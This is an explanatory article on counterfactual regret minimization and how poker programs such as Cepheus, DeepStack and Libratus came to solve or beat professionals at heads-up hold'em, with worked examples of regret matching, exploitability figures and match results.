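# Counterfactual regret minimization and how computers came to beat professionals at poker

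## Why is poker hard for a computer?

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) is an algorithm for computing strategies in games whose players hold private information. Four researchers at the University of Alberta introduced it in 2007 and tested it on poker. A program that runs CFR plays a game against itself, sometimes billions of times, and after each pass shifts towards the actions that would have earned more. Variants of CFR produced Cepheus, a program that in 2015 essentially solved two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. They also underlie the programs that beat professionals between 2016 and 2019 at poker in which players choose how much to bet.

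Émile Borel and John von Neumann, whose papers of the 1920s founded game theory (the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide), both wanted a rational account of bluffing in poker. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) points out that the checkers program Chinook took its first game from the world champion 17 years before any program won a meaningful match against poker professionals. Hidden cards make poker harder for a computer than checkers, even though two-player hold'em with fixed bets has fewer possible states. Poker is an imperfect-information game, which means that players cannot see everything that has happened, as they can in checkers, chess and go.

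### The game and its size

In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three shared cards then go face up on the table (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with another round of betting after each stage. On their turn, players may fold (give up the hand), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise (increase the bet). If there is no bet to match, they may also check (stay in without betting). If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins the pot. Two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, give the players something to play for from the start. Limit hold'em fixes the size of each bet and allows at most four per round. In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. Most of the research is on the two-player form, called heads-up.

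A player who holds two kings before the flop could be in any of 1,225 different situations, one for each pair of cards that the opponent might have. Since the player cannot tell these situations apart, the player has to act in the same way in all of them. Game theorists call such a group of indistinguishable states an information set, and it is the natural unit for measuring the game, because each one is a separate decision. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted them for heads-up limit hold'em by multiplying the card combinations that one player can see by the betting situations that one player can face:

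| Round | Card combinations | Betting situations | Information sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | 1,326 | 8 | 10,608 |
| Flop | 25,989,600 | 7 × 10 = 70 | 1.82×10^9 |
| Turn | 1,221,511,200 | 7 × 9 × 10 = 630 | 7.70×10^11 |
| River | 56,189,515,200 | 7 × 9 × 9 × 10 = 5,670 | 3.19×10^14 |

The sevens and nines are the numbers of ways a betting round can end with both players still in the hand. The total is 3.19×10^14 decisions. Some of these are the same problem with the suits renamed, and merging them leaves 1.38×10^13.

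Johanson counts 6.37×10^161 decisions in no-limit hold'em with blinds of $50 and $100 and $20,000 in chips per player. With blinds of $1 and $2 and stacks of $400, the proportions are the same, but the count drops to about 10^48 because there are fewer whole-dollar bets to choose from. Whether a bet is $99 or $101 hardly affects the strategy, so most of the 10^161 decisions are near-copies of one another, and any practical method has to take advantage of that.

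### Strategies that cannot lose on average

A player's strategy assigns a probability to each available action at each of their information sets. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time.

In a two-player game where one player wins exactly what the other loses (a zero-sum game), an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result. Let v be the dealer's average winnings per hand when both players follow an equilibrium. If the dealer sticks to it and the opponent changes strategy, the opponent by definition gains nothing, so the dealer loses nothing and still averages at least v. The same argument guarantees a player in the other seat at least −v. Over two hands with the seats swapped, the two guarantees add up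 to zero, so the equilibrium player cannot lose on average, whoever the opponent is. The swap is needed because the seats can be unequal, and Bowling and colleagues proved that the dealer has the advantage in heads-up limit hold'em.

An equilibrium player can still lose on any one evening, and the guarantee limits average losses without promising a profit. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player breaks even on average against everybody, including someone who always plays rock. An equilibrium player can do better in poker, because many mistakes cost the opponent money even when the player doesn't try to exploit them.

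Exploitability is the average amount that a strategy loses to the opponent best able to beat it, compared with equilibrium play. Researchers usually give both exploitability and match results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb/g. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g, the average of a whole big blind in one seat and half of one in the other. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid et al., 2017) reports that professionals regard 50 mbb/g as a sizable margin. With a big blind of $100, that is $5 a hand, which luck easily hides. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson et al., 2007), which introduced CFR, reports that a limit player who is better by 10 mbb/g needs over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead.

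With a third player at the table, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing, because an opponent can change strategy in a way that gains that opponent nothing but moves money between the other two players. A second problem is that strategies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate this in their paper on the six-player program Pluribus with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. Suppose three players each work out an equilibrium on their own, on a ring marked like a clock. One chooses the equilibrium at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock and stands at 12, while another chooses 1, 5 and 9 and stands at 1. Both equilibria are valid, but the two players end up side by side. This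 cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's strategy from any equilibrium forms an equilibrium with the other player's strategy from any other, as Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen note in *Potential-aware automated abstraction of sequential games*.

### Why looking ahead fails

Chess programs choose a move by searching several moves ahead and estimating the value of each position where the search stops. This works because the value of a chess position, meaning the result under best play from there on, does not depend on how the players reached it.

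Brown and Sandholm show how searching ahead can fail in poker with a version of rock-paper-scissors played in turns. Player 1 chooses first and keeps the choice secret, and then Player 2 chooses. Suppose Player 1 is a program that searches one move ahead and assumes Player 2 will follow the equilibrium strategy, which is to play each move a third of the time. Rock then wins, loses and ties equally often, so its expected value is zero, and the same is true of paper and scissors. Because all three moves look equally good, the program might play rock every time, and an opponent who noticed could then win every game by switching to paper.

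The error is giving the position after rock a fixed value, when its value depends on how often Player 1 plays rock. At the equilibrium frequency of one third, it is worth zero. If Player 1 plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, for an average profit of a tenth of the stake per game. A search for the single best move cannot account for this, because the player has to find the right probability for each move.

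Whether to bluff with a worthless hand depends on how the same player would have played hands they do not hold. Suppose all the cards are out, the pot holds $100, and a player who bets another $100 has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The opponent, whose hand is somewhere in between, can pay $100 for a chance at $200. If the bettor never bluffs, the opponent should always fold, and the unbeatable hands earn nothing extra. If more than a third of the bets are bluffs, the opponent profits by always calling. At exactly one third, a call wins $200 one time in three and loses $100 two times in three, so on average the opponent does no better by calling than by folding. A bettor with ten possible unbeatable hands should therefore bluff with five of the worthless ones.

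This is also why a program cannot solve a poker position in isolation, as it could a chess problem. The right action depends on how likely the opponent is to hold each hand. Those odds depend on how the opponent would have bet each hand in earlier rounds, which in turn depended on what the opponent expected the player now deciding to do. The right action may even depend on branches of the game that can no longer be reached. Strass's university lecture *Counterfactual Regret Minimisation* (2026) gives a small example. Chance picks X or Y. Player 1 moves left or right without seeing which, and Player 2 sees what chance picked but not what Player 1 did. Player 2's best reply after X depends on what Player 2 would have done after Y, because Player 1 took that into account when choosing left or right.

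### Learning from regret

To find an equilibrium, a program therefore has to work on the whole game at once. It can do this by playing against itself and correcting its strategy as it goes. CFR makes these corrections by regret matching, which the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains regret matching using rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar a game.

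Suppose you bet a dollar on rock-paper-scissors and lose by playing rock against paper. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won a dollar. Your regret for an action is what it would have earned minus what you did earn, so your regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Regret matching chooses each action with probability proportional to its total regret so far, so you next play rock with probability 0, paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If you then play scissors and your opponent plays rock, the new regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. These bring the totals to 1, 3 and 2, and the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Negative totals count as zero, and if no total is positive, all actions get the same probability.

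Regret matching is a poor way to play against someone who knows the method, because they can do the same calculations, predict your strategy and exploit it before your regrets adjust. The strategy also varies widely from game to game, though the average of all the strategies used so far settles down. When both players in a two-player zero-sum game use regret matching, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. The program therefore plays against itself in training and keeps only the average.

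Rock-paper-scissors has three actions to keep track of. In a game with several decisions, the equivalent of an action is a complete plan that specifies a move for every information set, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets. Bowling and colleagues report that Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and 288 information sets, has more than 10^86 plans, which is too many for any computer to store a regret for each.

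### Linear programming and its limits

Before 2007 the standard way to compute an equilibrium was linear programming, a general technique for making a quantity as large as possible under constraints that are all simple sums. For rock-paper-scissors, let r, p and s be the probabilities of the three moves and w the average result that the player can be sure of. The program maximizes w under three conditions, one for each move of the opponent:

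- against rock, p − s ≥ w
- against paper, s − r ≥ w
- against scissors, r − p ≥ w

The left-hand sides add up to zero, so w cannot be above zero, and it reaches zero only when all three probabilities are equal.

This way of writing out a poker game has one variable for each complete plan, so it becomes too large for the same reason regret matching does. In the 1990s Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel avoided the problem with an approach that the mathematician I. V. Romanovskii had outlined in 1962. They used one variable for each sequence of a player's own actions, so the size grows only in proportion to the game tree. By 1997 Koller and Avi Pfeffer could solve poker games with 140,000 nodes, or points in the tree, but limit hold'em has close to 10^18.

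Researchers tried to make poker small enough to solve through abstraction. They built a smaller game that resembled poker, solved it, and used the solution to play the full game. In *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker* (2003), Billings, Burch and colleagues reduced limit hold'em from about 10^18 states to a handful of linked models with about 10^7 each. They mainly did this by sorting hands into groups, or buckets, mostly by their chance of winning, and playing every hand in a bucket the same way. They also allowed three bets per round instead of the usual four. That seemed to make little difference, but a maximum of two changed the optimal strategies radically. The group called its solutions "pseudo-optimal" because there is no general rule for telling a harmless simplification from a damaging one.

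The resulting programs were much better than earlier ones, but still not good enough. Gautam Rao, one of the strongest online players of the day, beat one of them by nearly 50 mbb/g over about 7,000 hands. The match was too short to rule out luck, but Billings and colleagues thought that an expert who understood the program's design might sustain a win rate of 200 mbb/g or more.

A finer abstraction would have helped, but it needed too much memory. The 2003 models had six or seven buckets per player in each round and took up to two gigabytes; the group expected cleverer techniques to add one or two buckets. Four years later, in *Better Automated Abstraction Techniques for Imperfect Information Games*, Gilpin and Sandholm (2007) used an algorithm to choose the groups. They had room for 15 classes of hand before the flop, 225 on the flop and 900 on the turn, where the real game has some 55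 million distinct combinations of cards. Solving that one linear program took six days and 70 gigabytes. The solvers caused much of the memory problem, since Gilpin and colleagues estimated that even the fastest needed several orders of magnitude more memory than it took to store the game. Bowling and colleagues describe the growth as quadratic in the number of information sets, so a game ten times as large needs about a hundred times the memory, compared with ten times for CFR.

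## How does counterfactual regret minimization work, and how did it solve limit hold'em?

CFR keeps a running total of regret for each action at each information set, rather than for every complete plan. Leduc hold'em has 288 information sets with at most three actions each, so it needs fewer than 900 totals. Because decisions in poker depend on each other, Zinkevich and colleagues needed a measure of regret at a single decision that, when reduced at every decision, would also reduce the regret of the whole strategy.

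### Counterfactual regret

Their measure starts from the counterfactual value of an action a at an information set I:

v(I, a) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) · u(h, a)

The sum runs over the game states h in I. π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent make all the moves needed to reach h. u(h, a) is the player's average winnings after taking action a in h, if both players then follow their current strategies.

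The value is called "counterfactual" because its weight ignores the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had been trying to reach I. If the player's own probabilities counted, a decision that the player currently avoids would have no weight and would never improve, so the player could never discover that the avoided branch is good when played well.

Both players start by choosing all actions with equal probability. Each pass, or iteration, then has four steps:

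1. Go through the game tree and compute v(I, a) for every action, along with v(I), the average of these values under the current strategy.
2. Add the difference v(I, a) − v(I), which is the counterfactual regret, to the running total for that action.
3. Set the next strategy at each information set by regret matching, in proportion to the positive totals.
4. Add the strategy just used to a running average, weighted by the probability that the player's own actions lead to I.

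### One update in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. Player 1 can pass or bet one more chip, and Player 2 can call a bet or fold. If Player 1 passes, Player 2 can also pass, or bet, and then Player 1 can call or fold. If neither player folds, the higher card wins.

Suppose Player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet. Player 1 has either the jack or the king. Each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6, and Player 1 initially bets half the time, so each opposing hand has weight 1/12.

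| Action | Against the jack | Against the king | Counterfactual value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | +2 × 1/12 | −2 × 1/12 | 0 | +1/12 |
| Fold | −1 × 1/12 | −1 × 1/12 | −1/6 | −1/12 |
| Current mix | | | −1/12 | |

Calling is the only action with positive regret, so on the second pass Player 2 always calls with the queen, which is too often. Player 1's first update is also extreme, so Player 1 now bets with every jack. Player 2 calls with both the queen and the king, so each of these bluffs loses two chips, while passing and then folding would lose one. After the second pass, Player 1's total regrets with the jack are 5/24 for passing and 3/24 for betting, so on the third pass Player 1 bluffs with the jack three-eighths of the time.

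The strategies keep adjusting to each other in this way, and Player 2's average strategy settles at calling with the queen one time in three. A bluff with the jack then loses two chips against a king. Against a queen, it loses two chips a third of the time and wins one chip otherwise, for an average of zero. Across both hands, the bluff loses an average of one chip, the same as passing, so Player 1 gains nothing by bluffing more or less often.

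### Why the average approaches an equilibrium

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive counterfactual regrets at all of that player's information sets. The proof, in the full version of their paper, works backwards from the end of the game. At a player's last decision, the only regret is for the immediate choice. At an earlier decision, the regret for not following the best plan from there on is at most the regret for the immediate choice plus the regrets at the decisions that can follow. The proof requires players to remember everything they have seen and done, since otherwise two branches could lead to the same decision and the sum would count it twice.

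They also proved how fast the regret falls. After T passes, a player's average regret is at most

Δ · |I| · √|A| / √T

where Δ is the gap between the best and worst possible results, |I| the number of the player's information sets and |A| the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving the bound takes four times as many passes. For Kuhn poker it is about 34/√T chips, so a guaranteed average regret of 0.01 chips takes 11.5 million passes. Actual progress is much faster than the bound suggests. In the group's poker tests, the number of passes needed grew in proportion to the number of information sets, whereas the bound allows it to grow with the square.

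Low regret leads to an equilibrium because one player's winnings are the other's losses. Suppose Player 1 has lost an average of 0.05 chips per hand in training, and each player's average regret is 0.01. No fixed strategy would have done better than −0.04 for Player 1 against Player 2's play in training, so none does better than that against Player 2's average strategy. Likewise, Player 1's average strategy loses at most 0.06 chips per hand, whatever strategy Player 2 uses. If both players use their average strategies, neither can therefore gain more than 0.02 by switching, twice the average regret.

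If the players' results do not add up to zero, the argument fails because the two limits no longer enclose a single number. With three players, two opponents' strategies may also have changed together during training, and averaging each strategy separately loses that connection. CFR can still run on such games, but low regret no longer guarantees an equilibrium.

### The first poker programs

For limit hold'em, Zinkevich and colleagues used an abstraction that sorted hands by the average square of their eventual chance of winning. Squaring gives higher scores to hands whose prospects will soon become clear. A hand equally likely to end up with a 90% or a 10% chance scores 0.41, while one that stays at 50% scores 0.25. They made ten groups in the first betting round and split each group into ten in every later round. This left 1.65×10^12 game states and 57 million information sets. On each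 pass, the algorithm dealt one random sequence of groups and visited only the 18,496 states possible with it.

Two billion passes took less than 14 days on four processors. The resulting strategy was exploitable for 2.2 mbb/g within the abstraction and beat a descendant of the 2003 linear-programming players by 55 mbb/g.

The figure of 2.2 says little about the full game, where an opponent can distinguish between hands that the abstraction treats as the same. Nobody could measure exploitability in the full game until 2011, when Michael Johanson and colleagues found a fast enough way to compute the best reply to a strategy. The University of Alberta's entry in the 2007 computer poker competition, which also came from a variant of CFR, turned out to be exploitable for 298 mbb/g. Bowling and colleagues give these figures for it and for later Alberta programs:

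| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Average loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

Alberta's program Polaris narrowly lost a limit hold'em match against professionals in 2007 and narrowly won one in 2008. The winning version could still have lost 235 mbb/g to a perfect opponent, more than four times what professionals consider a sizable margin. Beating strong humans was therefore much easier than getting close to equilibrium. Matches between programs were also an unreliable measure of how close a program was to equilibrium. Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than its predecessors did, but it was far more exploitable because its makers had solved the abstraction in separate fragments.

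### Sampling the game

*Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, 2009) described a general method, Monte Carlo CFR, of which the random deals of 2007 were a special case. Each pass of ordinary CFR goes through the entire game tree, whereas Monte Carlo CFR visits a random part of it and scales the results so that the regrets are correct on average. One version, external sampling, tries every action of the player whose strategy it is updating but draws the cards and the opponent's actions at random. Another, outcome sampling, follows a single path from the deal to the end of the hand.

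In the Kuhn example, external sampling might deal Player 1 the jack and have Player 1 bet. Calling then wins 2 and folding loses 1, so the current mix earns 0.5 and the regret for calling is +1.5. If Player 1 had the king instead, the regret for calling would be −0.5. Each case comes up one time in twelve, so the expected regret is 1.5/12 − 0.5/12 = +1/12, the same as in the full calculation. The regret from a single sample can still have the wrong sign, as it does with the king.

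Because of this noise, sampling needs more passes, but each pass takes much less computation. For the 2007 version, Zinkevich and colleagues calculated that sampling cuts the computation per pass by a factor that grows with the square of the number of card groups, while the number of passes needed grows only in proportion to the number of groups. Lanctot and colleagues found that sampling could be much faster overall in various games.

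### CFR+ and later variants

CFR+ dropped sampling and made the full passes more effective. Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, reported that it typically needed a tenth or less of the computing time of earlier variants. Its main change is resetting negative regret totals to zero after every pass. Suppose an action has a total of −100 and then starts to gain 1 per pass. Under CFR, the action goes unused for 100 passes while the total climbs back to zero. Under CFR+, the total is already zero, so the action is used again on the next pass.

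CFR+ also gives pass number t a weight of t in the average strategy, so that early mistakes count for less, and it updates the players in turn instead of both at once. In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) proved that regret under CFR+ falls at least as fast as 1/√T, the same rate as for CFR. But CFR+ was much faster in tests on random games with 1,000 options per player, where it reached an exploitability of 0.001 in 83 passes and CFR took 510. CFR+ reached 0.0001 after 331 passes, while CFR had not reached it after 10,000.

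Much of this speed comes from updating the players in turn, though researchers still do not fully understand why. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, report that it usually gives a 10- to 100-fold gain. A common explanation is that the second player sees the first player's newest strategy, which works like a correct prediction. Li and Huang tested this on small games by giving the second player the same information as a one-off prediction, without adding it to the regret totals. The resulting strategies were 5 to 154 times further from equilibrium than those from alternating updates.

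Linear CFR, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm introduced in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018), weights pass t by t when computing both the regrets and the average strategy. After 100 passes, the first ten make up about 1% of the total weight, instead of the 10% they would have if all passes counted equally.

Recent work has adjusted these weights further or reduced the computation in each pass. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model repeatedly rewrite the code of CFR+ and kept the versions that did best on four small games. On 15 of 18 games, the final version had the lowest exploitability of the algorithms compared. Its most important change was to leave the first 500 of 1,000 passes out of the average. *Correlated Chance Sampling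 for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) spread the sampled cards more evenly over repeated visits. This cut exploitability by 19–34% in small poker games but made no clear difference in four endgames from no-limit hold'em. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the tables of regrets with neural networks, for games whose tables would be too large to store.

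### Cepheus

Solving limit hold'em without abstraction meant handling 1.38×10^13 information sets, about a thousand times more than in any game solved before. At four bytes per number, the regrets and the strategy would have taken 262 terabytes. Bowling and colleagues rounded the numbers to integers and sorted the hands to put similar ones next to each other. They could then predict each value from earlier ones and store only the prediction errors, in compressed form. This reduced the total to 10.9 terabytes, which still had to be stored on disk.

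The researchers split the part of the game after the second betting round into 110,565 pieces, one for each combination of earlier betting and shared cards, and divided these among 199 computers with 24 processor cores each. Another computer handled the start of the game and combined the results. Each pass took 61 minutes on average, and the whole run took 1,579 passes over 68.5 days, or 900 years of work for a single core.

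The resulting strategy, Cepheus, is exploitable for 0.986 mbb/g. Measured separately for each seat, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb/g on average as dealer against any opponent, and loses at most 89.7 mbb/g on average in the other seat. The dealer's advantage under perfect play is therefore between these two values.

As dealer, Cepheus opens by just calling only 0.06% of the time, and most experts also advise against that play. It almost never makes the last permitted raise in the first round as dealer, even with two aces, whereas some strong players do so with many hands. When it isn't the dealer, it plays more hands than most people do.

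Visitors to the Cepheus website played more than 3.5 million hands against it in two years and lost 170 mbb/g on average. Bowling and colleagues ranked the players with at least 500 hands by their results in half of their hands, then measured their results in the other half, so that lucky players would not be mistaken for good ones. The top fifth still lost 87 mbb/g in the other half.

### What "essentially weakly solved" means

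Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". They say "essentially" because the solution is not exact, but it is close enough that a person couldn't tell the difference in a lifetime. They imagined someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, always making the best possible reply to Cepheus. That comes to 61.3 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, or 5,000 mbb, so the lifetime average has a standard deviation of 5,000/√61,300,000, or 0.64 mbb/g. In one lifetime out of 20, luck will lower the average by at least 1.64 standard deviations, or 1.05 mbb/g. An opponent with a true advantage of 1 mbb/g would therefore still have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind.

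The threshold depends on how fast humans play. Over a billion hands, the standard deviation of the average result drops to 0.16 mbb/g, so a computer that knew the best reply could show that Cepheus is beatable.

A game is "weakly" solved when a strategy is known that secures its value from the starting position. A strong solution would give the best play from every position, including those that arise only after mistakes. That idea does not apply to poker, because later positions have no fixed value. The limit hold'em solution does not show how to win the most from a weak opponent, and it covers only two players and fixed bets.

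### The final strategy instead of the average

The proofs for CFR and CFR+ apply to the average strategy, but Cepheus plays the strategy from the last pass. Bowling and colleagues also computed an average but discarded it because it was more exploitable. They measured the final strategy directly by computing the best reply to it over the whole game, so the figure of 0.986 does not depend on the proofs. However, they had no reason to expect the final strategy of CFR+ to be good in other games.

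The final strategy can be poor. In *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023) ran the update rule of CFR+ on a game with three options per player and payoffs from −4 to 3. After 100,000 passes, a player could still gain around 0.1 by switching strategy, whether the players updated in turn or at the same time. They also proved that the final strategy approaches equilibrium under two modified rules that prevent abrupt changes.

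Another modified rule is closer to what solvers use in practice. Many now run a variant of CFR+ that predicts the next pass will bring the same regrets as the last one, and adds this prediction before choosing a strategy. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, added only half of the prediction. They proved that with alternating updates, the final strategies settle on a single equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game written as a table of payoffs. No such general proof exists for the full-prediction rule. On 15 larger games with several decisions, the half-prediction rule was about as fast as the leading solvers.

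## How did programs beat professionals at no-limit poker?

Cepheus stores a strategy for every decision in limit hold'em. No-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decisions, so earlier programs solved an abstraction with around 10^14 and translated the real game into it. One of them, Claudico, played 80,000 hands against four professionals in 2015 and lost by 91 mbb/g, nearly twice the margin professionals consider sizable. But luck affects each hand so much that Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, put the result only on the edge of statistical significance.

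### Why abstraction was not enough

Translation causes errors that do not arise with fixed bets. Suppose the pot holds $100, the opponent bets $150, and the nearest bet in the abstraction is $100. The program would treat a call as costing $100 for a chance to win $200, which is profitable if it wins more than a third of the time. The call actually costs $150 for a chance to win $250, so the program must win 37.5% of the time to break even. If it calls with a hand that wins 35% of the time, it loses $10 on average, and an opponent who notices can keep making bets of that size.

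Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling devised a test for such weaknesses called local best response. It uses a program's action probabilities to work out which hands the program is likely to hold, then picks the reply that would earn the most if nobody bet again. An opponent who planned further ahead could win more, so the test gives a minimum for the program's exploitability. Moravčík and colleagues report that local best response beat four abstraction-based programs, including top entries from the 2016 computer poker competition, by over 3,000 mbb/g each, about four times what they would have lost by folding every hand.

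Restricting bet sizes could alone cause losses on this scale. Moravčík and colleagues also tested a strategy that treated every hand separately but allowed only folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and going all-in. Local best response lost to this strategy when limited to the same bets, but won 2,403 mbb/g when allowed to choose from 56 bet sizes.

### DeepStack

DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, computes a strategy for the current situation each time it has to act, rather than storing one for the whole game. It uses that strategy for one action and discards it. Moravčík and colleagues call this continual re-solving.

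A poker position cannot be solved in isolation, so DeepStack keeps two lists of numbers from one decision to the next. The first is its own range, the probability that it would hold each possible hand given how it has played. If a strong hand and a weak hand were equally likely, and DeepStack always bets with the strong one but only half the time with the weak one, then after a bet the probability of the strong hand is two-thirds and that of the weak hand is one-third.

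The other list gives the opponent's counterfactual value for each hand the opponent might hold, which is what the opponent can expect to win after reaching this position with that hand. These values limit the new strategy, because an opponent who could earn more than the listed value with some hand could profit by steering play towards this position with that hand. DeepStack takes new values from its latest calculation after each of its own actions and each new card. Neither list needs updating when the opponent bets, so the program never has to round the bet to a size it has seen before.

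Before the turn, re-solving to the end of the hand would take too long, so DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the betting round. A neural network then estimates the value, from that point on, of every hand each player could hold. Because these values depend on how the players reached the position, the network takes both players' ranges as input, along with the pot and the shared cards.

Moravčík and colleagues trained one network on 10 million random turn situations, which they solved with a few bet sizes and without grouping cards. They trained another on 1 million flop situations, using the turn network to supply values at the end of the lookahead. With these networks and a handful of bet sizes, each calculation covers about 10^7 decisions and takes under five seconds on one graphics card.

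They also proved a limit on the exploitability of the method:

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

Here ε is the largest error in the network's values, T is the number of CFR passes in each calculation, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Better networks reduce the first term, and more passes reduce the second. The proof assumes that the lookahead includes every legal bet, but DeepStack considers only a few to play at human speed. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this voids the guarantee.

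### The DeepStack study

The International Federation of Poker recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries to play DeepStack online in November and December 2016. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands. They played 44,852 hands in all, and DeepStack won 492 mbb/g, with a 95% confidence interval of ±220.

To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers used AIVAT, which takes the program's result and subtracts an estimate of how much the cards and the program's own random choices helped or hurt it. If the possible river cards were worth $20 to the program on average, and the one that came was worth $80, AIVAT subtracts $60 from the result. It also averages over the other hands that the program could have held and played the same way. The corrections average out to zero even when the estimates are poor, so Burch and colleagues proved that AIVAT does not favour either side. Poor estimates leave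 more of the luck in the result.

With AIVAT, DeepStack's margin was 486 ± 40 mbb/g. An interval that narrow would have taken about 30 times as many hands with the raw results. Researchers still use the method. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), a test in which programs play against a commercial poker AI, reports an AIVAT score. *PokerSkill* (2026), which evaluates language models at poker, estimates that its 5,000-hand tests are as precise as about 150,000 unadjusted hands.

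Eleven players finished their 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The exception, Martin Sturc, won 515 mbb/g in chips, but his estimated result after AIVAT's correction for luck was a loss of 70 ± 119 mbb/g. The finishers lost 394 mbb/g on average, while the other 22 players lost about 740, nearly as much as they would have lost by folding every hand.

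Losses that large lend some support to an objection from Brown and Sandholm, who built Libratus. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, they point out that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists in the two-player game. They add that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs.

Moravčík and colleagues answer the second objection well, arguing that matches between programs are a poor guide to exploitability, as they were in limit hold'em. Two programs from the 2016 competition, Slumbot and Act1, were about equal when they played each other, but local best response won up to 4,020 mbb/g from Slumbot and 3,302 from Act1. It lost at least 350 mbb/g to DeepStack in every setting tried. A stronger test might still find a weakness, but DeepStack clearly lacked the one that had made earlier programs so easy to beat.

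The DeepStack study came before the Libratus match. It showed that DeepStack was much better than a broad group of professionals, but it did not test the program against the strongest heads-up players.

### Libratus

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus around a blueprint, a strategy for the whole game that they computed in advance by Monte Carlo CFR. The blueprint treats every hand separately in the first two betting rounds. In the last two, it groups the 55 million card combinations on the turn into 2.5 million buckets and the 2.4 billion on the river into 1.25 million. Libratus normally follows the blueprint only in the first two rounds. From the turn on, it computes a finer strategy for the part of the game that play has reached, without grouping cards.

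Earlier programs that solved subgames estimated which hands the opponent was likely to hold by assuming that the opponent had been following the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe because an opponent could exploit it by playing differently. Libratus instead uses safe subgame solving, which gives the opponent a choice at the start of the subgame.

Suppose the opponent can expect, according to the blueprint, to win $50 from this point with a strong hand and lose $30 with a weak one. Libratus solves an enlarged game in which the opponent receives a random hand and either accepts the blueprint's value for it or plays on against the new strategy. If the opponent would lose only $10 by playing on with the weak hand, they would do so every time, and the solver would have to adjust the new strategy. Libratus could always hold the opponent to the blueprint's values by repeating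 the blueprint, so the finer calculation can't do worse. In practice the values are estimates, but Brown and Sandholm proved that if none is off by more than Δ, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one that differs from the blueprint only in the subgames.

They measured the benefit on poker games small enough for exact calculation. In one, the unsafe method cut exploitability from 91.3 to 5.5 mbb/g, while the safe method cut it only to 22.6. In a larger game, the unsafe method raised exploitability from 41.3 to 397 mbb/g, while the safe method lowered it to 9.8.

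When the opponent makes a bet that is not in the abstraction, Libratus solves a new subgame that includes the exact bet, and repeats this as often as necessary. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving. In another small game, where the opponent could use a bet size missing from the abstraction, exploitability was 1,465 mbb/g with rounding and 119 mbb/g with nested subgame solving.

In the first two rounds, Libratus usually rounded bets to the nearest size in the blueprint. To close the gaps this left, a third part of the program, the self-improver, ran overnight during the match. It looked for first-round bet sizes that the humans used often and that were far from any in the blueprint, then computed replies to some of them. The humans' search for weaknesses therefore guided its improvements. The new replies approximated equilibrium play rather than exploiting particular players,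 so they would also work against other opponents.

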